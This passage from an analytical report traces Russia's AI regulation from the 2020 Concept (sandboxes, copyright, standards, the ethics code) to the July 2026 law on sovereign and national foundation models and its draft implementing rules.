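These arrangements made testing legal, but permanent rules had not followed by 2024. The Ministry of Transport's bill on highly automated vehicles, which would regulate their manufacture and operation, was still a draft when Neznamov and colleagues wrote in mid-2025. Ivanova also discussed it as a draft in 2026.

Waiting has some merit, since officials can learn from the tests which safety requirements are worth having. But a haulage firm may keep a lorry for ten years, and a three-year sandbox doesn't guarantee that it can use a driverless one for that long. The firm therefore has good reason to buy an ordinary lorry, even if the tests go well.

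### Intellectual property

Under Russian law in 2020, copyright depended on a person's creative contribution. A designer who used AI to sketch a poster and then reworked it could claim authorship, but one who typed a one-line prompt and accepted the first image might have no protection against copying.

The government feared that this would discourage companies from developing and using AI. The argument is stronger for users than for developers. An advertising agency loses something if rivals can copy its posters, but a developer that charges for access to its model earns the same fee either way.

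The Concept left officials to decide whether to interpret creative contribution more broadly or create a different form of protection for AI output. If they chose to protect the output, they also had to decide who would hold the rights and what exceptions would apply. Danshina told the legal news service Garant in 2020 that there was no good solution yet, mainly because countries had no common approach.

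A separate question was when developers could train AI on other people's works. Interests conflict more directly here, because a novelist may want payment or the right to refuse, while a developer that needs millions of texts cannot easily negotiate with every author.

The AI law of July 2026 settled only some of the copyright questions. Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow research organisation, points out in *Новые законы в России: ИИ и криптоэкономика* (2026) that it still does not specify when AI output has copyright protection or who its author is. The law allows developers of models with "national" or "sovereign" status to train them on licensed and openly available works. Authors have no right to opt their openly available works out. In August, Sostav reported plans for further amendments on the use of authors' works in training.

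### Exports and other industries

The Concept covers the remaining gaps more briefly. The government wanted to restrict AI exports only where they directly affected national security, and to update the list of civilian products exempt from controls on dual-use technology. In finance, it preferred to test new restrictions in sandboxes before imposing them generally. For construction, the Concept calls for laws that make building data easier to collect and reuse and that allow remote safety inspections where companies want them. For space, the government planned to ease civilian use of robotic components and develop rules for private spaceflight. For industry, the Concept calls for shared test sites for energy companies and clearer rules on who owns data from factory equipment.

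## How much was carried out, and what replaced it

### The plan of 80 acts

Part V of the Concept lists seven areas in which the government wanted new laws by 2024: financial support, simpler ways to bring products into use, cross-industry problems such as safety, barriers in particular industries, data, technical standards and international rules. The government set no target for the number of laws in any area and no penalty for a ministry that produced none. It planned to adjust its methods based on monitoring but named no body to do the monitoring.

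The government also foresaw that ministries' responsibilities for AI would overlap, and suggested making AI policy a separate function of the state. It also suggested a "regulatory guillotine", a quick way of abolishing outdated rules, to clear obstacles in individual industries.

A legislative plan was supposed to supply the missing detail. In a 2020 TASS interview, *Top economic official says global expertise to aid in AI rollout*, Deputy Minister of Economic Development Oksana Tarasenko said that officials were preparing a schedule of about 80 legal acts for the period to 2024. Some were general bills on matters such as personal data, sandboxes and civil liability, and the rest dealt with industries where existing rules stood in the way of AI. She expected approval at the end of 2020 or the beginning of 2021.

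Such a schedule would have let outsiders check progress item by item. The record on Tarasenko's group of general bills is mixed. Parliament passed laws on sandboxes and anonymised data, but by the end of 2024 its new rules on compensating people for harm from AI applied only inside sandboxes. When Neznamov and colleagues assessed the Concept's results in 2025, they did not measure them against the 80 acts.

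### Sandboxes, standards and certification

Russia had 16 sandboxes by mid-2025, most of them in transport and health, according to Neznamov and colleagues. The share in health was probably small. In September 2024, www1.ru counted 13 of 16 sandboxes as unmanned-aircraft projects. Adding the three road sandboxes would account for all 16, leaving none in health. But www1.ru may have included driverless road vehicles in its 13, since the Russian word *bespilotnik* can mean either a drone or a driverless vehicle.

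The Concept called for sandboxes in as many industries as possible, including public administration, construction, energy and finance, but they clustered around vehicles and drones. One likely reason is that the legal obstacle there is a specific rule that the government can suspend. For example, it can allow lorries to run without a driver on one motorway. An exemption does not help in a benefits office, where the rule was missing and nobody knew which decisions the law let a machine take.

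Work on technical standards had begun before the Concept. In July 2019 the Federal Agency for Technical Regulation set up a committee on AI, TC-164, which also represents Russia in the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The committee's programme for 2021–2024, in the version that the agency and the Ministry of Economic Development approved in December 2023, listed 131 planned standards in 14 areas, from data quality to water transport. Neznamov and colleagues count 12 approved standards, all for clinical medicine.

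The government had ruled out compulsory certification until standards existed, and Kharitonova wanted standards in place before parliament wrote any principles into law. Slow progress on standards would therefore have delayed the stricter forms of control as well.

Russia still had no compulsory certification for AI in 2025, but it did have Intellimetrics, the country's first voluntary certification scheme for AI across industries, which tests products against TC-164's standards. The certificate is meant to confirm that an algorithm performs as advertised and suits a particular working environment. For example, a factory buying software to spot cracked parts could ask for evidence that the software works under the lighting on its assembly line. But the developer of a weak product has no reason to apply, so the scheme protects only buyers who know to ask for a certificate. Neznamov and colleagues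 do not report how many products have one.

### The Code of Ethics

The Concept favored self-regulation, and the main result was the 2021 AI Code of Ethics. The AI Alliance, an association of large technology companies, wrote the code with support from the Ministry of Economic Development, the government's Analytical Center and academics. Companies can choose to commit to its principles, but the code is not binding.

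There is a reasonable case for starting with a code. Companies can revise it faster than parliament can amend a law, and it can cover uses that no statute yet deals with. It also gives developers some experience applying a phrase like "human control" to real products before a court has to interpret it. Kharitonova's objection to writing principles into statute too early also supports starting with a code.

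A voluntary code has the least effect where it is most needed, because careless companies can decline to sign it. Companies that do sign have helped choose the standard by which others judge them. The code gives people harmed by a signatory's product no claim to compensation. It could help prepare for legislation on liability or appeals but could not replace it, and the Concept's deadline passed without general legislation in either area.

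### The "more than half" estimate

Neznamov and colleagues write that more than half of the Concept's provisions had been fulfilled by late 2024. They don't list or count the provisions or explain their method, so readers cannot check the figure. All three worked at Sberbank, which had helped draft the Concept. Their first example of a fulfilled provision is Law 258-FZ on regulatory sandboxes, which Putin signed before the government approved the Concept.

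Any such percentage depends heavily on what counts as fulfilment. Many provisions only asked officials to study something, such as whether robots needed an emergency stop button. A generous assessor could count that as fulfilled after one working group had met, while a strict one would require a rule. The percentage also counts a minor change to technical manuals the same as a law on who pays for injuries.

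The claim that more than half of the Concept was carried out is believable if studies, pilot projects and partial measures count, but much less believable if only permanent rules in force do. On the day the Concept expired, the national data scheme was not yet running, compulsory insurance for sandboxes would not begin for another five days, and driverless vehicles had only experimental rules. Neznamov and colleagues themselves note that the Concept called for better legislation on public-private partnerships in AI, but the existing law covers information technology in general and has no comprehensive mechanisms suited to AI.

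In surveys by the state's National AI Development Center and the pollster VTsIOM, the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. The fall is consistent with the Concept having helped, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from other changes in those years. Even in 2021, about two-thirds of developers did not see regulation as a major obstacle, which suggests that removing legal barriers could not have solved most of their problems. The surveys also did not measure whether patients, passengers or benefit claimants were better protected.

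### International rules

The Concept's international aims were the least successful. The government had wanted Russian representatives to help write international AI rules, above all in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the United Nations. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of Europe expelled Russia and the OECD suspended Russian participation in its bodies.

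Russia thereby lost its place in the most important negotiations. In 2020 Tarasenko had described the work of CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee on AI, as very important and as a step towards a legally binding framework. The Council adopted that framework, a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in May 2024. Neznamov and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty on AI.

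Russia could still take part in the UN, but the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI only encouraged countries to develop their own rules, without describing what these should contain. Russia could also still work on technical standards through TC-164.

Russia also worked on AI rules through regional bodies. In December 2024 the parliamentary assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, a Russian-led military alliance, adopted *Рекомендации для государств – членов ОДКБ* (2024), recommendations on common principles for national laws on AI and robotics. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the State Duma, signed them as the assembly's chairman. The recommendations may bring the laws of Russia's allies closer together, but they do little to help Russian developers sell in Europe, which was part of the reason the Concept dealt with international rules.

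### From one concept to another

The Concept was written with medical software, drones and driverless cars in mind, and it does not cover general-purpose models that write text or computer code. Putin's revision of the National Strategy in February 2024 added ten definitions, including those of large foundation models and large generative models, and raised the number of regulatory areas from 9 to 28. One new task was to remove unjustified restrictions on large models, partly by defining the limits of their developers' responsibility.

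The revised strategy also put more pressure on potential users by providing for subsidies to be made conditional on introducing AI. The Concept had mostly tried to remove obstacles for organisations that already wanted the technology.

When the Concept expired on 31 December 2024, it had no successor, though the revised strategy still applied. The AI Alliance drafted one to run until 2030, using proposals from industry bodies. In August 2025 www1.ru reported that the Ministry of Digital Development had worked on the draft with the Alliance and would send it to other ministries for approval after expert discussion. The draft kept the human-centred approach and technological sovereignty, and added respect for free will and a warning against treating machines as people. It proposed no specific bills, so it would have given ministries even less to carry out than the 2020 document.

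### The 2026 law

Parliament acted faster than the ministries. The State Duma passed a law to support AI development on 8 July 2026, and Putin signed it on 26 July as Law 243-FZ. It took effect on 1 September, but many of its operative provisions do not apply until 1 March 2027.

The Presidential Council on civil legislation criticised the original version of the bill, which covered the whole AI market, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June lawmakers had narrowed the bill, dropping compulsory labelling of AI-generated content and postponing the rules on liability, data centres and cross-border models, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

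The final law regulates only large foundation models, so it leaves out most of the machines that worried the government in 2020. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which a program must meet to be covered. It must serve as a basis for other software, be usable for many different tasks, and have at least one billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. ChatGPT and Russia's GigaChat qualify, but a program that only looks for tumours in lung scans does not, and neither does the control system of a driverless lorry, however many parameters it has.

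The law also contains a single definition of AI. The Concept had advised against adopting one, but only for the period up to 2024. The definition, quoted in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), an analysis by the Russian law firm Firm.One, is worded much like the one in the 2019 National Strategy. The Strategy's definition required results "at least" comparable to a human's, which already covered better results, but the law's definition mentions these explicitly.

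The single broad definition does little harm within the new law, because the duties apply to the narrower category of large foundation models, but it could cause problems in other laws. Firm.One describes draft amendments that would make developing, introducing or selling AI technologies a strategic activity, so foreign investors would need state approval for deals. Because the AI law does not define "introducing" or "selling", the firm warns that the amendments could cover companies that merely use AI components in their products. For example, a bakery chain that uses software to forecast demand for bread might need approval to take on a foreign shareholder.

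### Sovereign and national models

The law centres on two categories of Russian model, which differ in how much of the model has to be Russian. In both, the developer must be a company controlled by the Russian state or by Russian citizens without foreign citizenship. Data must stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and the model must conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

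| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the Russian developer | Carries out development at every stage | Sets and changes the model's essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Repeating the development process | Developer must be able to repeat all of it, including training | No such requirement |

Developers with either status qualify for state support and access to state data. In return, they must take security measures, set rules for operating the model and keep enough technical documentation for others to assess its safety. These duties do not apply to developers of other large models, so a company can avoid them by seeking neither status.

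The government may soon restrict that choice. The law lets it decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) reported in November that the Ministry of Digital Development wanted to require them in education, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure, with some exceptions. Large companies pointed out that free foreign models are sometimes better. The minister, Maksut Shadaev, replied that Russian developers need demand and income to improve theirs. The ministry would let organisations run an open foreign model alongside a sovereign one, partly to compare the results. The government had not yet decided.

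Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in September that the law introduces no bans, as Maria Feshchuk reported in *Зампред Григоренко* (2026). That is strictly true, but for a hospital that had to replace a foreign model, the effect would be much the same as a ban. Such a requirement would fit the Concept's principle of technological sovereignty. It would be harder to justify under the Concept's narrow test for restrictions, because a foreign model running on a hospital's own computers does not endanger life merely by being foreign.

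Competition could suffer too. Firm.One expects that the competition authority could treat the developers of these models as dominant companies because of the cost of computing power and data, combined with state support and reserved markets. Tarasenko had already named the artificial monopolisation of some smart technologies as an obstacle to AI in 2020.

The copyright exception for training favours the same developers. It covers publicly available works only where no technical barrier prevents analysis, and a start-up that trains a small specialised model on those works cannot use it. No model can have the required status until the two categories take effect in March 2027. The law also requires providers to tell users who owns the rights to what a model produces, which leaves ownership largely to the provider's terms.

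### What the law leaves open

The law does not specify who is liable for harm. It allows developers of sovereign and national models to insure against liability, but an insurer still has to work out from the Civil Code whether a developer, a business customer or a user would have to pay. Roman Mezentsev, an independent expert on IT and banking technology, made this point in Vladislav Kulikov and Oleg Kapranov's report on the Duma vote, *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). He wanted explicit rules on who pays when a model's invented answer causes a loss.

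Mezentsev also criticized the law for adopting a risk-based approach without sorting uses of AI into levels of risk, a weakness it shares with the Concept. Another criticism was that the law does not give people a right to have a human review an algorithm's decision, such as a refusal of credit. The Concept had gone further on this point, at least for public administration, where the government wanted a way to review decisions made with the help of AI.

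From March 2027, people who make audio or video with a large foundation model may choose to label it as AI-generated, and social platforms with more than 500,000 Russian visitors a day must give them the means to do so. Fraudsters who fake a relative's voice will not label their recordings. Grigorenko told *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that the government was working on separate measures against deepfake fraud.

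Lawmakers defended the gaps as deliberate. Anton Nemkin, a Duma deputy, said they had avoided overloading the law with industry detail so that regulation could develop with the technology. Volodin expected the government to fill in the rules by decree, which would save time. That approach works for procedures such as registering a model, but changing who pays for harm will take another act of parliament, because a government decree ranks below the Civil Code.

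### The implementing rules

The main decrees were still drafts in late November 2026. On 27 November the Ministry of Digital Development published a package for public discussion, described in Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026). A developer seeking sovereign or national status for a model would first have it tested for compliance with the law and with Russia's "cultural context". The ministry proposes that the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences do the testing. The developer would then apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and consult the security agencies. A government commission would make the final decision, and the ministry would list approved models in a public register.

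The drafts would require the developer of a national model to control its essential characteristics independently and to be free to retrain it, even if this changes what the model does. That would exclude a company that only puts a Russian interface on a foreign service. Another draft would let developers request state data that officials have not yet catalogued. It excludes personal data and legally protected secrets, so it would not solve the shortage of medical records and other personal data that the Concept identified.

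The cultural test may also work against the Concept's aim of sparing developers from making separate products for domestic and foreign markets, because a model adjusted to pass the test may need different adjustments for customers abroad.

Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models and a larger number of national ones to be registered in spring 2027. The National Strategy, which the law falls under, may change again by then. In November 2026 Putin proposed extending it to 2036, according to Andrey Brazhnikov's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026).
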